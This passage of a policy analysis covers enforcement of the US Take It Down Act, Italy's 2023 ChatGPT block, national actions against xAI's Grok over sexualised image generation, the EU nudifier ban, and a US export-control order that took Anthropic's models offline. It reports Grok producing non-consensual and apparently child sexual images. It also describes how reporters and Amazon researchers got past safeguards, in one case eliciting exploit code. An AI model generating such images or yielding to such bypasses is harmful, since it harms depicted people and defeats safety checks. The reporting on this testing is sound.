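Other studies also found that platforms' own procedures served victims badly. Li, Kennon and colleagues (2025), in *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, interviewed 13 victims, who found reporting hostile, opaque and ineffective. Harlan, Jo and Crockett, in *Mapping the Burden*, compared seven large platforms and found that most left a reported image visible while they checked the report. Under the Act, victims still have to search for their own pictures, report each one and start again when it appears on another site. X's copyright forms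 did not spare them this work either, because in trials before the main experiment, X removed only the reported copy of a picture and left an identical one up in the same account.

### Enforcement since May 2026

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sent reminders to 15 companies in the week before the deadline, including Alphabet, Meta, Reddit, TikTok and X, according to the FTC's announcement of 19 May 2026. When the deadline arrived, the agency opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore removal requests or offer no way to submit them. A day later it warned nudify companies and threatened legal action against those that failed to comply, according to its announcement of 20 May 2026.

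In September the FTC was still inviting complaints, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), and in October it announced a December event for librarians called *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026). By early December it appeared to have brought no lawsuits and imposed no fines under the 48-hour rule, and it does not seem to have published how many complaints it has received. The lack of enforcement may mean that platforms are complying, that investigations are still under way, or that the agency lacks staff. Ferguson told Congress in May 2025 that the work would need more people and better systems, while the agency's budget was flat at $425.7 million, according to Biometric Update's *FTC chief warns deepfake takedown law requires urgent infrastructure overhaul*.

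Prosecutors have produced more visible results under the criminal ban. In April 2026 James Strahler, an Ohio man with more than 24 AI platforms on his phone, pleaded guilty to publishing forged images and became the first person convicted under the Act, according to *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026) by the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which campaigned for the law. In June federal agents seized the domain names of two sites, CFAKE and SOCFAKE. The sites held hundreds of thousands of fake images and videos, some showing heads of state, according to the Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. The agents had federal warrants, TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports, so a judge reviewed the evidence before the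 sites went offline. The 48-hour rule requires no such review before a platform deletes an image.

Platforms have disclosed little about their compliance. Meta said it had complied for several months before the deadline, according to Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*. The same article found that Instagram's reporting menu mentioned the detailed form for intimate images only in a small note at the bottom of the screen. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* noted in May that the Act does not require transparency reports and urged companies to publish figures voluntarily. No large platform appears to have done so.

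There are therefore no public figures on how many requests platforms have received, how many they granted, how long they took or how many were false. False requests would be hard to find anyway, because platforms do not have to notify posters and there is no public archive like Lumen's collection of copyright notices. Even *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, published in November 2026, relies on the old experiment on X for its evidence about removals.

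### False requests and lawful images

Civil-liberties groups expect the Act to cause the same problems as copyright notices. In CyberScoop's *Here's how the FTC plans to enforce the Take It Down Act*, Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US group that defends free expression online, argued that lawyers will always advise removing a post rather than risking a $53,000 fine. She approved of the simple reporting forms that the FTC requires, but expected platforms to remove whatever they could not verify in two days. People who want to silence lawful speech could exploit that.

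A request under the Act is nevertheless less effective than a copyright notice for hiding news. A moderator can see at a glance that an article about a gambling company contains no nude pictures, whereas a copyright claim takes some research to refute. But the moderator cannot see whether the requester is really the woman in a picture, or whether she agreed to its publication. The risk therefore falls mainly on people who publish lawful nudity, such as adult performers, photographers and sex educators, because rivals or harassers could pose as the person shown. If a platform automatically removes everything reported, any page becomes vulnerable to false requests.

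Commercial pornography is an awkward case even when the takedown request is honest. A performer who sold a video to one site may find a pirated copy on another, and can plausibly say she did not consent to its publication there. The Act would then give her a faster remedy than copyright law does, a result Congress probably did not intend.

The FTC lists messaging among the services the Act covers, and Congress exempted email but not encrypted messaging apps. A company that cannot read its users' messages cannot check a reported picture in context or search for copies, so strict enforcement could push it to weaken its encryption.

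Supporters reply that leaving an abusive image up does more harm than wrongly removing a consensual one. A wrongful removal loses the poster some audience or income for a time, but strangers can copy an abusive image that stays up, and no later decision will undo that. Harlan and colleagues therefore want platforms to remove a reported image first and check afterwards. This is a good argument for fast temporary removal, but the Act requires no check afterwards, so a wrongful removal can become permanent.

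Congress had reason not to copy copyright law's counter-notice, which an abuser could use to get a picture back online unless the victim sued. But Congress could have required platforms to notify the poster, keep the picture offline and let an independent reviewer hear both sides without revealing the victim's address. The FTC asks platforms only to keep the requester informed. Orrick advises its clients to notify the poster as well, which takes little effort and would reveal some mistakes.

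### Political use of enforcement

Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the bill himself, because nobody was treated worse online than he was. That same month he dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners. Critics fear that the agency could threaten platforms that host his opponents and spare friendly ones. Branum doubted that the FTC could enforce the law fairly, because it has no experience regulating content moderation. The agency is too small to pursue every violation, so it has to choose its cases, and a company out of favour with the White House could struggle to prove that politics influenced the choice. The FTC can punish a platform only for leaving images up, so any political pressure would only increase removals.

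The record so far neither confirms nor dispels this fear. Ferguson sent the same reminder to companies of very different politics, including X, whose owner, Elon Musk, had worked for Trump. But letters take the agency little effort, and favouritism would more likely show in whom it sues. The law's narrow scope offers some protection, because a president who objects to a mocking cartoon or a critical article cannot truthfully call it an intimate image. A realistic fake nude made as satire is a harder case. The criminal ban might not apply to it, because that ban exempts matters of public concern, but the removal duty has no such exception.

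## National orders against chatbots: ChatGPT in Italy and Grok in 2026

A platform can delete a fake nude picture within the 48 hours that US law allows, but the chatbot that made it can produce another within seconds. In January 2026 several governments therefore acted against a chatbot itself, xAI's Grok. Some demanded that it stop producing one kind of picture, while others blocked the whole service. Italy had forced ChatGPT offline nearly three years earlier, and economists have measured some of the resulting harm.

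### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault in OpenAI's ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The order relied on Article 58(2)(f) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets a national authority limit or ban the use of personal data. DataGuidance's *Italy* lists five articles of the regulation that the Garante accused OpenAI of breaching. The main complaints were that OpenAI did not tell people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting it in bulk to train its models, and did not check users' ages.

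The Garante's chair could issue the order alone because Italian rules allow this when a case cannot wait for the full board. The board must ratify the measure within 30 days or it lapses, as the digital-identity specialist Nat Sakimura explains in notes to a translation of the order. Disobeying the order can bring three months to two years in prison. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company had 20 days to report what it had done and offer its defence.

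The Italian order restricted only the use of data, but a chatbot cannot answer a question without processing what the user typed. OpenAI therefore blocked access for users in Italy, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes. The US order against Anthropic likewise stopped more than it formally covered.

On 12 April the Garante published its conditions for lifting the order. According to the Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023), OpenAI had until 30 April to inform the public better, settle the legal basis for training on users' data, and respect the rights of people whose data it held, including those who had never used ChatGPT. The chatbot returned on 28 April, after about four weeks. By then OpenAI had published more about its use of data, offered Europeans a form for objecting to its use in training, and started asking Italian users to confirm their age.

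These were modest changes. A child can click a button claiming to be 18, and OpenAI did not have to retrain its models without the disputed data. But the Garante got them within a month, while its full investigation took almost 21 months to produce a fine. Italy was the only EU country to block ChatGPT, but people elsewhere in Europe also got the objection form, without losing access. It is hard to know whether OpenAI would have made the same changes if given a deadline without a block.

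### The fine that did not survive

In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and required a public awareness campaign. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not been open with users, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025, as Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports, and annulled it on 18 March 2026.

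The court decided the case on jurisdiction alone, without examining whether OpenAI had broken the law, according to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026). In cross-border cases, the GDPR normally gives the lead to the authority in the country where a company has its main European office. OpenAI had no office in the EU in March 2023, so any national authority could act against it, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. By the time the Garante issued its fine, OpenAI had set up in Ireland.

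OpenAI obeyed the original order and negotiated to have it lifted, so no court appears to have tested whether the block was lawful. To block ChatGPT today, an Italian authority would probably need the GDPR's emergency procedure, which lets a national authority act in its own territory for up to three months even when another country has the lead. The 2023 block was well within that limit.

### What Italian programmers lost

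ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy with almost no warning but stayed available in neighboring countries, so economists could measure what people lost. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France, before and after the block. Other economists used the same method, called difference-in-differences, to study hateful tweets in Germany.

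Their main measure was the software release, a finished version that a developer publishes for others to install. On the first two business days after the block, Italian developers who listed an employer or other organisation were about half as likely to publish a release as they would otherwise have been. After that, the researchers found no difference. In their abstract, they described the two-day fall as a drop in output of around 50 percent.

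That description overstates the result. A developer in this group had only a 2.4 percent chance of publishing a release on any given day, and the block cut that chance by 1.2 percentage points, or about half. With roughly 960 such developers in Italy, that amounts to about two dozen fewer releases over two days. The margin of error runs from a drop of about 10 percent to one of about 90 percent. Broader measures of activity, such as the amount of code developers submitted, showed no clear change, and neither did releases by users who listed no organisation.

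Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced the paper with a revised version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which dropped the 50 percent figure. They enlarged the sample to more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and covered the first four working days of the block. They found no overall effect on how many Italians produced something on a given day, with a margin of error that rules out a fall of more than about 4 percent. But on a measure of routine work, the chance that a user closed an "issue" (a reported bug or task), they found a fall of about a third, from a low base of 1.4 percent a day.

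Less experienced programmers did slightly better without ChatGPT. Those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The increase in accepted changes holds up after a correction for the number of comparisons in the study, but the increase in output becomes doubtful. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time to faulty code that ChatGPT presented as correct, or that the chatbot had distracted them.

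Anyone who cites the Italian block as proof that halting an AI service is ruinous therefore relies on a result that its authors have replaced. The newer result does not show that halts are harmless either. It covers only four days and one occupation, and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, stayed available throughout. ChatGPT was also only four months old, so few companies depended on it.

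Italians also looked for ways around the block. On the first working day, Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The average increase over the week was 21 points. The researchers had no data on actual VPN use, so they looked at Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. The number of Italians connecting through Tor's unlisted entry points, which are harder for websites to recognise, rose by about 9 percent that week, while ordinary Tor use hardly changed. These figures don't measure how many people regained access to ChatGPT, and many employers forbid such tools on office computers.

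The asset manager Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* found that, during the block, shares in Italian companies whose work was more exposed to generative AI did about 8.7 percent worse than shares in similar European companies. Washington University in St. Louis, where some of the researchers work, presented this as evidence of damage to firms' productivity in *How Italy's ChatGPT ban hurt businesses, economy*. But 8.7 percent of a company's value is far more than a month without one chatbot could plausibly cost. Investors may have expected Italy to restrict AI again, or something else may have hurt the same shares.

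### Replika and DeepSeek

The Garante had used the same power eight weeks before the ChatGPT order. In February 2023 it told Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, to stop processing Italians' data, mainly because Replika did not check ages and could give children sexual replies. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million.

The Chinese company DeepSeek was less cooperative. In January 2025, days after its chatbot became popular worldwide, the Garante asked what personal data the company collected and where it stored the data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data immediately. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but the website remained accessible and people who had already installed the app could keep using it.

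The Garante had leverage over OpenAI because the company wanted to return to Italy and had a reputation to protect in Europe. DeepSeek had no office in the EU, and the order bound the company but not the internet providers that could have blocked its site. DeepSeek also publishes its model's weights, so an Italian company can run the model on its own computers. The order does not reach that use, but the Garante's main worry does not apply to it either, because the data never go to China.

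### Grok's pictures, month by month

Grok answers questions on the social network X, and it also has its own website and app. On X, a user could reply to a woman's photograph with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. No earlier "nudify" app had a built-in audience as large as X's.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Users start getting Grok to undress women in photographs |
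| Late December 2025 | The requests become a mass trend on X |
| 2 January 2026 | India's IT ministry gives X 72 hours to report how it will stop the pictures; French ministers refer Grok to prosecutors |
| 8 January | The European Commission orders X to keep its documents on Grok until the end of 2026 |
| 9 January | X limits Grok's picture replies to paying subscribers |
| 10 January | Indonesia becomes the first country to block Grok |
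| 11 January | Malaysia blocks Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opens an investigation into X |
| 14 January | xAI says that Grok on X will no longer show real people in revealing clothing; California's attorney general opens an investigation |
| 16 January | The Philippines blocks Grok |
| 21 January | The Philippines lifts its block |
| 23 January | Malaysia lifts its block |
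| 26 January | The European Commission opens a formal investigation |
| 1 February | Indonesia lifts its block |
| 3 February | French investigators search X's Paris office; the UK's data protection regulator opens an investigation |
| 19 March | By this date, only paying subscribers can use the picture tool on Grok's website and app |
| June | Canada's privacy commissioner finds that Grok broke Canadian privacy law |
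| 14 October | Ofcom narrows its investigation |
| 23 November | Two US state attorneys general sue Musk's companies |
| 2 December | The EU's ban on AI "nudifier" tools starts to apply |

India's directive, issued before its three-hour rule, threatened X with the loss of its safe harbour. Indian officials later said that X had blocked about 3,500 posts and deleted about 600 accounts. That was a small response compared with the number of pictures Grok was producing.

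### Counting the pictures

At least 23,000 of the pictures were child sexual abuse material, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. The figure is an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which classified a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million pictures that Grok posted on X from 29 December to 8 January. About 100 pictures in the sample, or 0.5 percent, appeared to show children in a sexualised way, and the group scaled up that share to the full 4.6 million.

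Because the sample contained so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. Reviewers also had to guess ages from the pictures, and their category was broader than the law in many countries, where courts would not treat every picture of a teenager in a bikini as abuse material. But the count covers only X. The Paris non-profit AI Forensics recovered 800 pictures and videos made with the separate Grok website and app, and judged that almost 10 percent showed very young-looking people in sexual activity.

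The campaign group's method also gives a total of about 3 million sexualised pictures, or some 270,000 a day. A separate count over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January found 6,700 an hour, or about 160,000 a day, 84 times the combined output of the five largest deepfake websites. The two estimates probably differ because they cover different days and define "sexualised" differently. Both include many pictures of women in swimwear, which the US duty to remove intimate images would not cover, and some that users made of themselves. Even if only one in ten showed a real woman who had not agreed, that would be 16,000 to 27,000 pictures a day.

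### What the demands changed

X's first restriction, on 9 January, did little more than require a paid subscription for the feature. People without one could still alter photographs with X's "Edit image" button or on Grok's own website and app. The restriction of 14 January limited what kinds of pictures people could make. The next day, Ofcom (2026) called this change a welcome development but kept its investigation open.

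Reuters reporters then tested the new limits with photographs of themselves and colleagues. Grok made sexualised pictures in response to 45 of their 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month, even when the reporters wrote that the person in the photograph had not consented. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) repeated this finding in October. A working filter should have refused nearly all of these requests, because they were direct and the reporters told Grok that they were doing something wrong. The sample is small, however, and the reporters were trying to make the safeguards fail.

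The public flood of such pictures on X subsided because Grok's account largely stopped posting them in its replies. That spared many women the humiliation of finding them under their own photographs. But anyone could still make a fake nude in private and post it elsewhere. In June the magazine Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, as well as public guides to getting around the restrictions, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which now owns xAI, told investors that the legal risks connected with Grok exceeded €460 million.

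The January changes are difficult to attribute to any one government. X introduced its paywall after the letters from India and the European Commission but before any country had blocked Grok. The stricter limit came four days after Indonesia's block and two days after Ofcom opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10 percent of X's worldwide revenue. Advertisers, app stores and the press were also putting pressure on the company.

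### What the blocks changed

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines could act within a day because they blocked Grok through internet providers and did not need xAI's help. Such a block stops people in the country from making pictures with Grok unless they use a VPN. It does much less to protect the country's women, because a user in Texas could still use Grok to undress a woman from Jakarta in a photo, and Indonesians could still see the result on X, which stayed online.

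The governments lifted the blocks after 22, 12 and 5 days. Malaysia had said that its block would last until X and xAI proved that they had effective safeguards. It then accepted the company's confirmation that safeguards had been added, which Engadget criticized in the headline *Malaysia lifts ban on Grok after taking X at its word*. The regulator did not say what the safeguards were, according to The Jakarta Post (2026). The Philippines at least had several agencies assess the risk, as ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* reports, and it got a commitment from xAI to remove certain tools.

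Italy had handled this step better in 2023. The Garante published its conditions, so outsiders could check whether OpenAI had met them. If a government halts a service without publishing what would end the halt, the public cannot tell whether it later lifts the halt because the danger has passed or because it wants the dispute to be over. Reuters was still getting sexualised pictures out of Grok in late January, while Malaysia and the Philippines were restoring access, which suggests that those governments wanted the dispute to be over.

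| Measure | How soon it worked | What continued | Lawful use lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's order on ChatGPT | About a day | Some use through VPNs and Tor | All ordinary use in Italy for four weeks |
| Asian blocks on Grok | About a day | Picture-making by users abroad | All ordinary use of Grok for 5 to 22 days |
| Demands that Grok stop making sexualised pictures | About two weeks | Private picture-making on Grok's website and app | Harmless edits of photographs that the filters also refuse |

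A block harms the public more than a demand about one kind of output, since people who ask Grok about football results lose access along with those who abuse it. Nobody seems to have measured that loss in the three Asian countries. The Italian evidence suggests that a short interruption does little harm when users have alternatives, and Grok had plenty of competitors in 2026. The narrower demand leaves other users alone but depends on the company's effort, so a regulator has to keep testing the product after the company announces a fix, as Reuters did.

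The two methods can also work together. If a company ignores a specific demand, the threat of a block gives it a reason to reconsider. A government that starts with the block has already used its strongest threat, and its citizens will press it to accept whatever the company offers.

In October 2025 the Garante ordered Clothoff, an app that only makes fake nudes, to stop processing Italians' data. The order affected hardly any lawful use. Grok, by contrast, is a general chatbot with one dangerous feature. Switching off its photo editing until the safeguards worked would have stopped most of the harm and left the rest of the chatbot running.

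### Ofcom's slower route

British law gives companies much more protection before a regulator can act. Ofcom must gather evidence and issue a provisional decision, then give the company a full chance to respond before it decides. It opened its investigation of X on 12 January and had made no provisional finding on Grok by 14 October, when it last updated its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had dropped its questions about children's access to pornography for the time being, after X closed a gap Ofcom had found in its age checks, and would concentrate on illegal content.

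Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block a site, a possibility a British minister mentioned in Parliament in January, according to Fortune's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026). The court can grant an interim order before the investigation ends, but this takes nearly as much evidence as a permanent one. Oliver Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, told a parliamentary committee that the court procedure is "not a process that enables particularly speedy action". In his letter, *Online Safety Act* (2026), he suggested that Parliament consider letting Ofcom itself order a company to take urgent interim steps, with suitable limits and safeguards.

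Griffiths's suggestion makes sense for a case like Grok's. Nine months is too long to wait when a feature produces thousands of abusive pictures a day. With an interim order, Ofcom could have made X suspend photo editing without deciding whether X had broken the law. Interim orders would also carry less risk than a block, because a mistaken one would remove only one feature. Even so, Ofcom might not be able to reach the whole problem under present law, because it says its powers over standalone chatbots are limited, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. The US removal duty has a similar gap between X and the Grok app.

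American states have gone to court instead. Two Democratic attorneys general argued in November that Musk's companies had harmed consumers by launching Grok without adequate safeguards, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). Three teenagers from Tennessee had sued xAI in California in March, after a Grok user turned pictures of them into abuse images. They asked the court for an immediate output order, which would stop Grok from making such pictures.

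### The EU's ban on nudifiers

The EU decided to regulate the tools in advance, through an amendment to its AI Act that started to apply on 2 December 2026. The amendment bans AI systems for making sexual pictures of children, or of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers apps built for the purpose and general systems whose makers have not taken reasonable measures to prevent such use. Breaking it can bring the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

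A company can meet a standard of reasonable measures by filtering requests and testing its filters, even if a determined user occasionally gets past them. The January version of Grok, which made the pictures on direct request, would have had great difficulty meeting it. Regulators will still have to decide how many failures are too many, and companies will dispute borderline pictures.

Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new rule. Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms already have to assess and reduce the risks of new features, and she is studying how that duty should have prevented the Grok scandal. The Commission's investigation of X was still open when the ban took effect, almost a year after the pictures flooded the network. Her point is a good one about X, but the Act regulates platforms and search engines, so it does little about standalone apps that make a picture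 for one user, whereas the new ban covers them.

Operators of small nudify apps may ignore such orders. Ofcom has issued 31 fines, totalling more than £7 million, against 11 companies under the Online Safety Act. Most are small companies based abroad. By October only two had paid, a total of £135,000.

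## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone within five hours of receiving the US Commerce Department's letter of 12 June 2026. The company is based in San Francisco and faced criminal penalties. By contrast, most of the companies that Ofcom fined have not paid. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government had never before used export controls to withdraw an AI model already in public use. Much of what is known about the decision comes from unnamed officials and people close to the companies, and some of it comes from only one side.

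### The executive order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find unknown software flaws and combine them into working attacks. The company judged it too dangerous for general release. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic first gave access to 12 US technology and finance firms, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own systems.

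Mythos prompted President Trump to sign Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) summarises its main parts. Agencies must strengthen their own cyber defences and set up a clearinghouse with industry for finding and patching software flaws. Prosecutors must prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Within 60 days, officials had to devise a test of AI models' hacking abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The National Security Agency (NSA) leads this classified testing.

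The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers of such models. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) explains that a developer could ask whether its model qualifies and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government would choose together. The White House had planned a 90-day review but dropped it after industry leaders argued that it would slow American companies relative to China, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The order states that the section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

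### Three days in public

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June, before the framework existed, with the strongest safeguards it had ever used. Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, went only to Glasswing partners. Fable 5's main safeguards are *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be some distance from anything dangerous.

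Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that, according to a source close to the company, Anthropic had notified the government of the release date several times and nobody had objected. But relations were already strained. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. *The Washington Post* reported that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. SK Telecom, which some press reports named as the firm, denied any link with China. The *Post* also reported that the NSA was urging emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

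Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a way to prompt the model to identify security flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan, citing sources familiar with Amazon, report that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, not only Anthropic's.

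At least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Jeffrey Kessler, the export-control official, later told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global reported. Officials had about a day between Jassy's call and the order, so either they evaluated the finding very quickly or they had already judged much of the risk. The second explanation is plausible because the NSA was reportedly already pressing for controls.

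The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday. Officials say they spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without saying what it was. The often-repeated 90-minute deadline therefore comes only from Anthropic's side and concerns the phone call, not the letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. Users lost access by about 10 p.m.

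### Why everyone lost access

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before making the models available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States. It did not mention American users. The export rules count nearly everyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident as foreign, so the order also covered some of Anthropic's engineers in San Francisco.

People sign up for a chatbot with little more than an email address, which doesn't reveal their nationality. Their internet address suggests where they are, but a VPN can disguise that, and it can't distinguish a Canadian in Texas from an American there. To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to check identity documents for a service with hundreds of millions of users, and a mistake could have brought criminal charges.

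Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose for Anthropic. That is possible, since a halt that affected Americans put more pressure on Washington than one that affected only foreigners. But nobody has described a quick way to separate American users from foreign ones. Commerce could have written a narrower order, for example by naming countries or particular customers. When it began to relax the restrictions two weeks later, it used a list of organisations.

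### Two accounts of the flaw

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest public account of the government's case. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused and the government reluctantly turned to export controls. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as describing a bypass that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Another official called the controls a last resort "after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

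Anthropic's decisions lend this case some force. The company had judged the unrestricted model too dangerous for the public, so Fable 5's safety depended on its safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* argues that if users could easily bypass them, Fable 5 might pose the kind of risk that would justify intervention with any other technology. Speed also matters more here than with most harmful posts, because an attacker who obtains a working exploit keeps it after the model goes offline. Amazon, as a large investor, had a financial reason to play the problem down.

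Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow. On the day of the order, it wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence, which essentially described asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. After reviewing Amazon's report, Anthropic tested other models on the same problems and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration of an exploit. If that is right, attackers could still use other models to get everything Amazon's researchers had obtained from Fable 5.

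Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions normal defenders would ask. She thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders argued in an open letter that nothing about Fable 5 was uniquely dangerous, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

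Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest, and its account changed slightly. Its 12 June statement mentioned only the discovery of minor, previously known flaws, but the code that demonstrated an exploit appeared in its 30 June post. Its tests show that Amazon's particular results were nothing new, but they don't show that the same technique could never have produced something worse.

| Claim | Who makes it | Evidence from elsewhere |
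|---|---|---|
| Officials asked for hours before they acted | Unnamed officials | An Anthropic source says the company learned of a national security threat only at 1 p.m. on Friday |
| Anthropic had 90 minutes to remove the models | Sources close to Anthropic | The formal letter came more than four hours after the call |
| The bypass could make a cyber weapon work | Sacks | The government has published no technical evidence |
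| Weaker models could do the same | Anthropic | Moussouris considered the findings routine defensive work |
| A China-linked group had already used the bypass | Unnamed sources quoted by the news site Semafor | Anthropic says officials never raised this with it |

The published evidence supports Anthropic's description of the flaw better than the government's, but the government has kept its own evidence secret. Kessler said the technical assessments came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, it is hard to see how its assessment could have justified an emergency halt. CAISI's findings could settle the matter, but officials had reportedly told it earlier in June to stop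 publishing its evaluations.

A disagreement about when a government should act underlies the factual dispute. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) contrasts two approaches. A government can ask whether a model adds anything to what attackers can already get, which was Anthropic's test. Or it can act whenever a model has a dangerous ability, because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, and proof that it is new may come too late. The second approach is easier to administer but could cover nearly every advanced model. An official told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats because they did not exceed the bar that Mythos had set. This reasoning sounds like the first approach, under which officials would have needed to show that the bypass reached Mythos's special abilities.

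### Suspicions of retaliation

Anthropic had been fighting the Pentagon for months. It refused contract terms that would have let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, because it wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled it a "supply chain risk", which it had never done to an American company, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

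Sacks denied that the order had any connection with the Pentagon dispute. His denial has some support, because officials also had OpenAI restrict a new model two weeks later, though they did it by request and no one has reported a threat of prosecution. The government's suspicion of Anthropic may have affected its methods more than its decision to act.

### The way back

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. According to press accounts, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no AI company knows how to build. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) cites people familiar with the talks as saying that they progressed after Amodei stepped back and his co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick.

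Lutnick's letter of 26 June allowed more than 100 US companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5. Their foreign employees could use it too, as could Anthropic's. Mythos 5 therefore came back online before Fable 5, although it had weaker safeguards. That was reasonable, because the government knew who the Mythos 5 users were, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report, and says it blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. That figure does not show how well Fable 5 would withstand other techniques. The government had reportedly demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, but it accepted a very good defence against the bypass it knew about.

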